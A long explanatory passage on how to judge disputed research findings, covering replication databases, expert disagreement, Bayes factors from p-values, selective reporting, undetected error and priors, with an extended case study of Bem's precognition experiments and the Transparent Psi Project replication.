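### Replications, critiques and replies

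Most contested papers are not retracted, so the replication record usually matters more than retraction status. FORRT, a network for open and reproducible research, maintains two databases of replications. *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* (Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo, 2026) reports that the older one, FReD, includes statistical data and has over 1,000 coded and validated replications. Its successor, FLoRA, links each original study to later attempts to repeat it but leaves out the statistics, which lets it cover more fields and grow faster. Users can search FLoRA by DOI through the online atlas that lists the attempts to repeat Bem's work.

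FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* gives the atlas's size as more than 4,400 original findings, but not all of them have been retested. FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* gives the breakdown.

| Recorded outcome | Original studies |
|---|---|
| Successful replications | 979 |
| Failed replications | 770 |
| Mixed outcomes | 586 |
| Replications with no recorded outcome | 96 |
| No replication on record | 1,975 |

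The last group presumably consists of studies whose original data someone has reanalysed. FORRT calls this a reproduction. It can reveal a miscalculation but can't show whether the effect would appear in new data.

The table is a poor guide to how often science in general replicates, because researchers don't choose studies to repeat at random, and Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe their database as "neither comprehensive nor representative". The list in FORRT's *Browse by journal* is mostly psychology and economics, so an assistant checking a claim in physics or chemistry should expect little help from it. Röseler and colleagues say that even in psychology, replicability is unknown for over 95 per cent of research. If a search of the atlas finds nothing, the assistant should report that it found no replication, not that the finding has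 never been tested.

FORRT bases its outcome labels on how the replication team describes its own result, and warns that a replication may fail because of chance, a small sample, poor execution or a different setting. An assistant should therefore read the reports and compare their sample sizes and methods before it tells a user that a finding "failed to replicate". It should also look for published criticism and the original researchers' reply, since a critic may have misunderstood the method. The atlas links to discussions on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers.

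An assistant without search can report the replications it remembers, say roughly when its knowledge ends, and ask whether the user knows of later ones. It should name a specific author or result only if it is confident the detail is correct, because inventing a failed replication would be as harmful as inventing a supporting study.

### How a literature search can favour positive results

A thorough search can still return a one-sided set of papers. *Dead Science Walking* is a position paper about AI systems that carry out research, but its argument also applies to an assistant looking up a claim. Publication bias leaves fewer negative results to find. A query phrased as a hypothesis then tends to match abstracts that support it, because papers reporting no effect often use different words or leave the negative finding out of the abstract. The model next summarizes the retrieved papers fluently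 and drops some of the caveats. If another model grades the summary, it may give it a higher score for sounding fluent and confident. Without inventing anything, an assistant could collect the early, positive papers on ego depletion (the idea that self-control runs down with use) and miss the large replication that found little support for it.

Chauhan's numbers are weaker than the argument. They start from the "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92 per cent are reported as successful and compares this with a project in which about 36 per cent of 100 studies replicated, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. But a failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false, and 100 studies can't represent a whole discipline. Chauhan calls the result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

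Chauhan then multiplies three factors, 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluation, and concludes that such a system can amplify the bias by a factor of about 2.18. He chose these values after reading studies of related biases, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The model also requires every factor to be at least 1, so the calculation could never have shown a search reducing the bias, as a search designed to find negative results might.

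An assistant can run such a search with little effort. It should look up the claim in the user's words, then search again with terms such as "failed replication", "no effect" and "comment on", and check later papers that cite the source. If it can't search, it should assume that the literature it remembers has the same bias, since its training data came from the same journals.

### Who disputes the claim, and what credentials show

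By this point, the assistant may have found that qualified critics dispute a qualified author's claim. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts without becoming one. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of each expert's competence (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

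According to Goldman, credentials show that established authorities judged someone to have mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Bem's professorship is therefore good evidence that he knows how to run an experiment. It is much weaker evidence for precognition, because the psychologists who certified his competence did not endorse that claim by doing so. Peer review has the same limit.

A novice often can't assess the technical arguments directly, but Goldman thinks a novice can still learn from how the two sides respond to each other. If one side answers every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns that polish and quick replies can mislead. So an assistant should check whether the authors' reply addresses the specific criticism, however confident it sounds.

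Counting experts is harder than it looks, because some of them may only be repeating others. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If X and Y both believe a claim, the combined evidence is:

**Bayes factor for X's belief × P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)**

Suppose X is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false, which gives X's belief a factor of 3. If Y is a former student who follows X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the factor stays at 3. If Y instead ran a separate experiment, and would agree 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true but only 20 per cent if it is false, the factor rises to 12. Five supportive papers from one laboratory may therefore be little better evidence than one. The same applies to the majority, since a hundred sceptics who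 all rely on one failed replication have not run a hundred independent tests.

Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs as an example of how interests can influence conclusions. Of the reports with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may also choose to study the drugs most likely to succeed, so industry funding is a reason to read a paper more carefully, not to reject it. Goldman adds that a whole discipline can share a bias, which is much harder for an outsider to detect.

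He suggests that track records may be the best evidence. Anyone can see whether an astronomer's predicted eclipse takes place, even without knowing how the astronomer calculated it. Unlike a juror, who can't investigate an expert's past, an assistant with search can look up whether an author's earlier findings held up.

A good record in one field carries over poorly to another because, as *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines it, expertise requires having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. His work in chemistry gave him neither the results of clinical trials nor practice in judging them, and medical researchers who ran studies did not find the benefits he had promised. If the user with the vitamin C trial adds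 that a double Nobel laureate agreed, the assistant should give that very little weight.

Coming from another field isn't always a reason to discount someone. Many questions need evidence from several fields, and a statistician who criticises the analysis in a psychology paper is working within statistics. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders are justified in judging for themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they know when and to whom to defer. The assistant should apply this to critics as well as supporters, so a physicist who dismisses a psychology experiment without reading it has no special authority.

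When the assistant reports the dispute, it should say which specialists object and whether they object to the data, the analysis, the interpretation or the claim's plausibility. If it is working from memory, it can describe the main objection and the field it comes from, and leave out the names of any critics it isn't sure about.

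## How far a published result should change belief

After reading a paper and looking up what later studies found, an assistant has to decide how much the result should change its answer. Bayes' rule requires a Bayes factor for this, but most papers report only a p-value. The assistant can convert the p-value into a maximum Bayes factor, reduce that to account for selective reporting, and consider whether an undetected error would explain the data just as well. The estimate will be rough but is often good enough to tell "probably true" from "probably false".

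### From a p-value to a Bayes factor

*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) derives a limit on how strongly a p-value can support an effect. If there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so one between .03 and .04 turns up as often as one between .73 and .74. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common. The Bayes factor is how many times more often a p-value like the observed one turns up when there is an effect than when there is none.

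That depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows in advance. Sellke and colleagues therefore describe the p-values from real effects with a family of curves, *ξp*^(*ξ*−1), where *ξ* lies between 0 and 1. When *ξ* is 1, the curve is flat, as it is with no effect. Smaller values pile the p-values up near zero. They then pick the *ξ* that makes the observed p-value as probable as possible, which turns out to be −1/ln *p*. Putting this back into the curve gives:

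**largest Bayes factor for the effect = 1 ÷ (−e × *p* × ln *p*)**

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies to p-values below 1/e, or about .37. At p = .05, ln *p* is about −3, so the limit is 1 ÷ (2.718 × 0.05 × 3), or about 2.5.

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | A prior of 1% rises to at most | Prior needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 2.5 | 2.4% | 29% |
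| .01 | 8 | 7.5% | 11% |
| .005 | 14 | 12% | 7% |
| .001 | 53 | 35% | 2% |

Bem's curtain experiment had a p-value of .01, so by this formula it multiplies the odds of precognition by 8 at most. The true factor is probably smaller, because the formula uses the curve most favorable to the effect. Sellke and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. At least 23 per cent of the drugs with a p-value very close to .05 do nothing, and the share is typically close to half.

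That 23 per cent corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3.4, not 2.5, because it allows for hypotheses tailored to the exact result. The limit in the table rules out such tailoring by assuming that, when an effect is real, p-values become steadily more common towards zero. The limit also assumes a precise hypothesis of no effect, such as a hit rate of exactly 50 per cent. A hypothesis like "the new drug is no better than the old one" covers a range of values and needs a different calculation.

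The p-value must also be valid, and selective reporting can make it invalid. If a reported p = .01 was the lowest of twenty p-values from independent outcomes, the corrected p-value is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or .18, and the largest possible Bayes factor falls from 8 to about 1.2.

### The share of positive findings that are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used three quantities to calculate what share of a field's statistically significant findings are true. *R* is the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for every false one. Power, written 1 − *β*, is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. The significance threshold, *α*, usually .05, is the probability that a false hypothesis gives a significant result.

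For every false hypothesis tested, there are *R* true ones. On average, the true ones produce (1 − *β*)*R* significant results and the false one produces *α*. The share of significant results that are true is therefore:

**(1 − *β*)*R* ÷ ((1 − *β*)*R* + *α*)**

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that this is Bayes' rule in another form. The prior odds are *R*, and the Bayes factor is (1 − *β*)/*α*. With 80 per cent power and the usual threshold of 0.05, the factor is 16.

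If researchers test 10,000 plausible hypotheses, half of them true, and their studies detect 4,000 of the true ones and produce 250 false positives, 94 per cent of the positive findings are true. If they test 10,000 implausible hypotheses, of which only 100 are true, equally good studies will detect 80 of the true ones and produce 495 false positives, so only 14 per cent of the positive findings are true.

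The factor of 16 is higher than the limit of 2.5 for a p-value of .05 because it is an average over all significant results, including those with p-values of .0001. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) recommends using power divided by *α* before the data are in, and the Bayes factor afterwards. An assistant that knows the exact p-value should use it. Ioannidis mistakenly uses the average in an example about genes and schizophrenia, where a p-value that barely crosses .05 makes an association 12 times more probable. Twelve is the average for all significant results at the example's 60 per cent power, but a result that only just reaches significance justifies a factor of 3 or 4 at most.

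### What selective reporting does to these figures

Ioannidis then adds a bias term, *u*. This is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive, for example because they picked a favourable subgroup after seeing the data. The Bayes factor of a positive finding becomes:

**(1 − *β* + *uβ*) ÷ (*α* + *u*(1 − *α*))**

The table shows the effect with 80 per cent power and a threshold of .05.

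| Negative results turned positive (*u*) | Bayes factor | A prior of 50% becomes | A prior of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 94% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 85% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 72% | 2.5% |

A plausible claim survives a fair amount of bias, while an implausible one ends up close to where it started.

Selection between studies has a similar effect. If ten teams test the same false hypothesis, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets a significant result. If the hypothesis is true, at least one success is almost certain. So when a user brings the one success and nobody has published the other nine attempts, the Bayes factor is about 2.5, not 16. (In the schizophrenia example, Ioannidis gives an increase of only 1.5 times for ten teams, but the paper's own formula gives 2.5.)

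Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the model weakens every study so much that even a meta-analysis can provide only modest evidence, which they thought made the argument partly circular. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formulas accept any significance threshold, but that bias does limit how strong the evidence can be. If a study had perfect power and no false positives from chance, its Bayes factor would be 1/*u*. With bias *u* at 10 per cent, no finding could multiply the odds by more than 10.

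The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about *u*, which Ioannidis assumed instead of measuring. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, and its critics think its assumptions are too pessimistic, according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* An assistant therefore shouldn't apply one value of *u* to all of science. It should use a much lower value for a preregistered trial that reports every planned analysis than for an exploratory study with dozens of outcomes.

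A fixed ceiling on how far a result can change belief is also odd when the p-value is extremely small. Trying different subgroups can easily turn a p-value of .08 into .04, but it will hardly ever produce one in a billion. A faulty instrument or a participant who can see the answers can produce a p-value that small.

### Why strong data also make error more probable

The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses such a case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. In an experiment reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy, with a one in five chance of guessing each one correctly. Over 37,100 attempts, guessing would produce about 7,420 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 77. Stewart had 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations above that average. If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations,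 anyone whose prior probability for telepathy wasn't tiny would now have to give it a probability of 0.999..., with over a hundred nines.

Jaynes still didn't believe it, because someone may have made mistakes in the records, Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the researchers may have left out the bad days. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the honest mistakes, but "undetected error" is less loaded. *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* (2012) lists similar problems in research on extrasensory perception (ESP), including unconscious cueing, in which an experimenter gives away the answer without meaning to. Each of these would produce an excess of hits as readily as telepathy would, so the excess isn't evidence for telepathy over them.

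Suppose a real effect has a prior probability of one in a million, an undetected error has a prior of one in a hundred, and the data are 100,000 times more probable under either than under chance. The posterior probability of each explanation is its prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products for all three explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Relative probability of the data | Product | Posterior |
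|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Undetected error | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.89% |
| Chance | 0.989999 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10% |

The data have almost ruled out chance, and the result is almost certainly due to error. A reader who ignored the possibility of error would have given the effect a probability of about 9 per cent, which is 900 times too high.

More data of the same kind won't make the effect more probable, because they would support the effect and an error equally. Even if the results were 100 times stronger, the probability of the effect would still be about one in 10,000. If a better design cut the prior probability of error from one in a hundred to one in 10,000, data of the original strength would raise the probability of the effect to almost 1 per cent.

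Jaynes goes further and says that sensational data have the opposite of their intended effect. That is too strong for this example, where the probability of a real effect still rose a hundredfold. The probability would fall only if the data were more than about 100 times as likely under error as under a real effect. This can happen, for instance, when the scores are more regular than even a genuine ability would produce.

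### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

Sceptics often make this kind of argument with the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The idea is much older than the wording, and O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces versions of it back to 1708. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we should believe a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. This test is close to Jaynes's condition that error must be less probable beforehand than the effect. Stewart's results fail Jaynes's condition if the priors are anything like those in the table.

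Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), explained why extraordinary events need stronger proof. Witnesses can deceive or be deceived, and the less probable the event, the more probable these explanations are by comparison. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote that extraordinary claims require extraordinary "proof". The astronomer Carl Sagan used the now familiar wording, with "evidence" instead of "proof", in the *Washington Post* on 16 December 1977. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found no earlier use. Sagan's book *Broca's Brain* (1979) made the wording popular.

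Taken literally, the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence fails in simple cases. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* describes a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and reports that someone drew number 79 from an urn of 1,000 numbers. The prior probability of that draw was one in a thousand, yet the report is 90 per cent likely to be true, and nobody would ask for extraordinary evidence. But if the urn held 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reported that someone drew the white ball, the report would be less than 1 per cent likely to be true.

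The two events are equally improbable, but a false report of "white" is much more likely than a false report of 79. A witness who lies about the number has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would seldom pick 79, so that report has a Bayes factor of about 9,000. A witness who lies about the colour can only say "white", so that report has a Bayes factor of 9. Laplace adds that if the witness had an interest in number 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability that 79 was drawn would drop from 90 per cent to 7.5 per cent. A researcher who hopes for a particular result is in a similar position.

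So the maxim holds if "extraordinary evidence" means a Bayes factor large enough to outweigh the prior odds. Such evidence need not look unusual.

Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which lets people use the saying against any idea the majority dislikes. For example, critics called the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago extraordinary, even though considerable physical evidence supported it. Deming would restrict the word to claims that a massive number of observations directly contradict, and would require those earlier observations to match the new case in every respect. Cold fusion is not an extraordinary claim under this definition.

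Deming's complaint is fair, but his definition of an extraordinary claim is too narrow. Every new design for a perpetual motion machine differs in some detail from the ones that failed, so none would count as extraordinary under it. Evidence about similar machines and about the conservation of energy still bears on the new design. An assistant can respect Deming's point by telling the user which observations make a claim improbable. If it can't name any, it shouldn't use the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

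### Whether priors are arbitrary

All of this depends on priors, and Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objects that we cannot know them. *Addendum on Statistical Inference and ESP* argues that if priors count against ESP, they must count in every other paper too. Each author would then have to state a prior and justify it, and it is unclear what principles they would use.

Many conclusions don't require an exact prior. A result with a Bayes factor of 8 leaves a claim improbable whether its prior was one in a million or one in a hundred. The prior must be above 11 per cent for the claim to become more likely true than false. An assistant can give the user that threshold and explain why it thinks the prior is above or below it. If the prior could reasonably be on either side, the assistant should say that the paper doesn't settle the matter.

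Someone who ignores priors and believes every result with p = .05 in effect still assumes that every hypothesis has a prior probability of at least 29 per cent. That is far too high for precognition and too low for many routine predictions.

Priors can also rest on more than personal taste. *R* is a fact about a field, and the record of earlier claims of the same kind gives a rough idea of it. Without such a record, the statistician I. J. Good suggested working backwards from imaginary results. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the chapter containing Jaynes's discussion of Stewart, opens with this method. For example, in an imaginary experiment with no possible error, someone names cards that each have one of five equally likely symbols. If nine correct answers in a row would leave you undecided between ESP and luck, your prior for ESP is about one in two million, because nine lucky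 guesses have a probability of 1/5⁹. Jaynes used this method to arrive at a prior of about one in ten billion.

Two honest people can still get very different answers from Good's method, so the objection has some force. This is a good reason for an assistant to assess the study's strength separately from its own prior and tell the user about both. The demand for consistency is also right, because an assistant that asks about priors, selective reporting and undetected error only when it dislikes the conclusion is using the method to dismiss evidence reflexively.

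### Whether a sceptic can still learn

The other common objection is that someone with a very low prior can never learn that they are wrong, since they can always attribute contrary data to error. This has some historical support. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth wrongly dismissed meteorites as folklore.

Scientists who had doubted that stones fall from the sky changed their minds after stones fell at Laigle in France in 1803 and Jean-Baptiste Biot and others studied the fragments. Laplace was among those convinced. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst also met disbelief at first when they developed a way of analysing magnetic resonance signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thinks other scientists would have accepted a claim of a 50 per cent improvement immediately. The method won acceptance after he and Bretthorst gave away their computer programs so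 that doubters could try it on their own data.

In both cases, the new evidence made error a much worse explanation, so the sceptics did not have to raise their priors first. Laplace made the same point about a hundred dice that all land on the same face. We would not believe one person who told us this, but we should accept it if we saw it ourselves, examined the circumstances carefully and had other witnesses confirm it.

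Independent replication can make even a very improbable experimental claim credible. Suppose several laboratories test the earlier claim, which had a prior probability of one in a million. Each gets data as strong as in the earlier example and has its own one in a hundred chance of an undetected error. The probability of a real effect is one in 10,000 after one laboratory, about 1 per cent after two, about 50 per cent after three, and about 99 per cent after four. Each new laboratory multiplies the odds by roughly 100 because, if the effect were not real, one more separate error would be needed to produce the same result. The calculation fails if the laboratories share a flaw, such as the same faulty software.

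Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, likewise show that replication makes positive findings much more likely to be true. Replication is a demanding test. In a survey they cite of reported links between genes and common diseases, only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

A sceptic becomes unteachable by inventing a new, unspecified error every time researchers rule out the last one. An assistant can guard against this by naming the errors it has in mind and the design that would exclude them. For a card-guessing experiment, it might ask for automatic recording, a participant in another room, a preregistered number of trials, and a repeat by a team that expects to find nothing. If the experiment still finds the effect under those conditions, the assistant has to consider the effect more likely, even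 if the conclusion still seems absurd.

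## Psi research, where positive results support an improbable claim

A user who takes psi seriously can cite Bem's 2011 paper, dozens of replications, more than forty years of telepathy experiments and a favourable review in a leading psychology journal. An assistant will be tempted to dismiss all of this if it knows only that most psychologists disbelieve in psi, and may give in to the user if it looks only at effect sizes and p-values.

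### The proponents' evidence

Bem took four familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. In the curtain experiment, the reward came after the choice it was supposed to influence. In a related experiment, a choice counted as a hit if it avoided an unpleasant photograph. In the priming experiments, participants judged whether a picture was pleasant and then saw a word such as "beautiful" or "ugly". People usually respond faster when a matching word comes first, and Bem predicted the same effect when it came afterwards.

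In the habituation experiments, participants chose which of two matched photographs they liked better, and the computer then flashed one of the two several times, too briefly for them to notice. Repeated exposure tends to make unpleasant pictures less upsetting and erotic ones duller. Bem therefore predicted that people would prefer the picture about to be flashed if it was unpleasant and avoid it if it was erotic. In the recall experiments, participants saw 48 nouns, typed all they could remember, and then practised a random half of the list. Bem predicted that they would already have remembered more of the words they were about to practise.

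The average effect across the experiments was d = 0.22, with a combined p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. Bem also gave his software and instructions to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Bem and three colleagues combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, including Bem's own. The table gives some of their results, using an effect size nearly the same as d.

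| Experiments | Number | Participants | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 12,406 | 0.09 |
| Replications by other researchers | 69 | 10,082 | 0.06 |
| Exact replications only | 31 | 2,106 | 0.08 |
| Curtain-type experiments | 14 | 863 | 0.14 |
| Recall experiments | 27 | 4,601 | 0.04 |

"Feeling the Future: A Meta-Analysis of 90 Experiments on the Anomalous Anticipation of ..." reported a Bayes factor of about 5 billion for all 90 experiments and 3,853 for the replications by researchers other than Daryl Bem. It also calculated that 544 experiments with almost no effect would have to be missing from the analysis to reduce the average effect size to a trivial 0.01.

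The other main body of evidence comes from ganzfeld (German for "whole field") experiments, which reduce ordinary sensation. A participant reclines in an isolated room under red light, with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise playing through headphones, and describes whatever comes to mind for 15 to 30 minutes. In the usual version, a partner in a distant room looks at a randomly chosen picture or video clip. The participant then tries to identify that picture or clip from a set, typically of four, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

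Tressoldi and Storm (2024) summarise the earlier meta-analyses in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. A 1985 analysis of 28 studies found a hit rate of 38 per cent. A computer-controlled version of the experiment, run under guidelines that a leading proponent and a leading critic had agreed on, gave 32.2 per cent. Thirty further studies gave 27 per cent, and the researchers who collected them found no significant effect, although a later recount of the hits gave p = .036. Tressoldi and Storm's own analysis of 78 studies from 1974 to 2020 found an average effect of about 0.08, with a Bayes factor of 89.5. The effect was 0.13 for participants chosen for traits thought to favour psi and 0.04 for everyone else.

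Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University, reviewed the meta-analyses for the main types of psi experiment in *The experimental evidence for parapsychological phenomena* (*American Psychologist*, 2018). He concluded that the results together support the reality of psi and that fraud, poor methods or selective reporting cannot easily explain them. A user could fairly say that few disputed claims in psychology have so many studies behind them.

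### What the critics found in the data

In the issue that carried Bem's paper, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that a Bayesian analysis of the same data did not support precognition. Bem and two statisticians replied that a more reasonable Bayesian analysis did support it. The two groups disagreed mainly about how large the effect would be if it existed. A hit rate of 53 per cent is weaker evidence for a hypothesis that also allows for rates of 60 or 80 per cent than for one that predicts only small effects, because the first hypothesis gives less probability to rates near 53 per cent.

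Other critics thought the results were too good and suspected that Bem had left out failed experiments or analyses. If each of nine experiments had a 60 per cent chance of reaching significance, for example, eight or more would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time. Bem answered that he had omitted one exploratory experiment, which he mentioned in the paper and had already presented at a conference. He also said that his results held up under several analyses.

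Schwarzkopf (2014) notes in *We should have seen this coming* that most replications by sceptical researchers failed. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated Bem's recall experiment three times, with preregistered plans and a total of 150 participants, and found no significant effect (p = .83). Pooled, the 150 participants gave roughly an 85 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, but only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.08. These failures are therefore good evidence against an effect as large as Bem reported, but weak evidence against a much smaller one.

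Jeff Galak and colleagues ran a much larger set of recall experiments in 2012, with 3,289 sessions, and also failed to find the effect. Bem and colleagues object that 2,845 of these sessions took place online without supervision. They also suspect that slow tasks such as recall let conscious strategies interfere with psi, since the faster tasks in their meta-analysis had an average effect of 0.11 and the slower ones 0.03. But they divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, so their explanation needs to be tested on new data.

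The meta-analysis is also less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. The Bayes factor compares a real effect with no effect and assumes that the 90 experiments are a fair sample, so it can't rule out biased reporting as the explanation. One test for such bias, based on the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, reduces the average effect from 0.09 to 0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.05). Most of the other tests leave a positive effect. Bem and colleagues point out that small studies can differ from large ones for reasons other than bias, but whether any effect remains depends on which correction is used.

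The ganzfeld studies have a similar weakness. Under Tressoldi and Storm's formula, an effect of 0.08 means a hit rate of about 28.5 per cent in a four-choice test. A study would need nearly 1,000 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, but the average study had 43. They recommend 245 trials, which would be enough only for a much higher hit rate of about 32 per cent. They also calculate that the effect would almost disappear if researchers were four times as likely to publish positive results as other results, and they concede that a moderate bias of this kind may explain the effect.

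On the other hand, the Parapsychological Association has encouraged the publication of null results since 1976, and only about a quarter of the ganzfeld studies were significant. In *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016) simulated practices such as stopping a study once its results looked good. According to Tressoldi and Storm, such practices could inflate the ganzfeld effect, but allowing for them in the simulation did not reduce it to zero. An assistant can therefore say that bias plausibly explains the ganzfeld results, but not that anyone has shown it explains them fully.

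### Refusing to look at the data

Arthur Reber and James Alcock answered Cardeña in the same journal with *Searching for the Impossible*. They argued that psi claims cannot be true because they conflict with basic principles of physics, such as causes coming before their effects. In their view, data that appear to show psi must come from error, chance or fraud, so they saw no need to examine the studies Cardeña had reviewed.

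Part of this argument is sound. The enormous evidence that causes precede effects justifies a very low prior for precognition. As Jaynes argued about telepathy, an undetected error can easily be the more probable explanation of a striking result. But saying that psi "cannot be true" amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no experiment could change. If the data are irrelevant, so are the failed replications, and Reber and Alcock could not cite them against psi.

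Refusing to examine the data also leaves the positive results unexplained. One group of critics, quoted by Bem and colleagues, called his paper "of objectively high quality" by the standards of the time. Readers therefore had to doubt either their ideas about time or the standard methods of psychology. Examining the paper led many psychologists to doubt the methods, and *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* (2025) lists it among the events that led to reform. An assistant that agrees with Reber and Alcock's conclusion about precognition should still explain the experiments to the user.

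### The Transparent Psi Project

The most useful response to Bem was an experiment that both sides helped design. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated the curtain experiment because it had produced the largest average effect in the meta-analysis. They recruited a panel of 15 researchers who interpreted Bem's results as psi and 14 who did not. The panel included Bem and Wagenmakers.

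After the panel criticised a draft protocol, the organisers revised it and asked the panel to rate it from 0 to 9. According to the study's supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project*, ten proponents and thirteen sceptics completed this second round. The proponents' median ratings were 8.5 for methodological quality and 9 for security against questionable research practices, and the sceptics' were 8 for both. The panel also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome before anyone collected data, so neither side could later reinterpret a result without others noticing.

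Most of the safeguards covered the period between preregistration and publication, when researchers can still make mistakes or tamper with data:

- The experiment ran on a central server, which sent each result directly to a public repository that kept every earlier version of the file. Anyone could watch the totals change.
- Experimenters followed a manual and a checklist, and had to submit a video of a practice session. The organisers rejected 20 of the 47 videos, often because the experimenter had explained the task badly or risked revealing a participant's sexual orientation.
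- The organisers tested the procedure on 184 people beforehand and kept those results out of the main analysis.
- Outside auditors examined the software, the data and the conduct of the sessions.

Participants followed Bem's procedure and made 36 guesses each, half of them with erotic pictures as the reward. The researchers would draw a conclusion only if four statistical tests agreed. The supplement includes simulations of how often they would reach each conclusion.

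| True hit rate | Concludes for precognition | Concludes for chance | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| 50.2% | 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 50.5% | 39% | 15% | 46% |
| 50.7% | 88% | 3% | 10% |
| 51% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The study would therefore almost always detect an effect a third as large as Bem's, but would usually miss one of 0.2 percentage points.

Ten laboratories in nine countries collected data from January 2020 to April 2022. The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses on erotic trials and were right 49.89 per cent of the time, compared with 53.07 per cent in Bem's experiment. All four tests favoured chance at the first planned analysis. The result also contradicts the meta-analysis. Its average effect of 0.14 for this type of experiment would mean a hit rate of about 51.7 per cent with 18 erotic trials per person, which is above the new study's 99.75 per cent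 confidence interval of 49.11 to 50.67 per cent.

Kekecs and colleagues also tested an explanation that some proponents favour, in which gifted people score above chance, others unconsciously score below it, and the two groups cancel out. If people differed consistently in this way, their scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials should correlate, but the correlation was only 0.026. The experimenter's belief in psi made no detectable difference either. One laboratory, which contributed 5,188 of the erotic trials, belonged to Patrizio Tressoldi, who co-authored both meta-analyses and scored 23 out of 36 on a scale of paranormal belief.

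### The correction

James Kennedy, a member of the panel, audited the project again after publication and found departures from its plan. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in a *Correction*, acknowledged five:

- An outside service recorded only the starting version of the software, although the paper had described continuous tracking.
- The server overwrote its log of who had accessed it every few days.
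- The software auditor had ties to one of the participating laboratories.
- Experimenters restarted at least five sessions after crashes, which the manual forbade.
- The team added two test accounts to the list of exclusions ten days after data collection began. This removed 81 records, of which 19 were erotic trials.

The restarted sessions and excluded records are far too few to matter. The gaps in the software record are more serious, because the paper had presented it as protection against fraud. According to the correction, some of these faults could have cast doubt on a positive result. A positive result would have needed very strong protection against error to overcome the low prior, so it is fair to apply a less strict standard to a result at chance, which most people expected.

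A proponent could still reply that somebody might have hidden a real effect. Lowering the hit rate from 53.07 per cent to 49.89 would have required removing about 1,200 hits. Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory could have done something similar by submitting computer-generated guesses, and that their system couldn't easily rule this out. Their safeguards were much better at preventing false positives than deliberate sabotage. But nobody has produced evidence of sabotage, and it would have had to affect most of the laboratories.

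### The Bayes factor for both experiments

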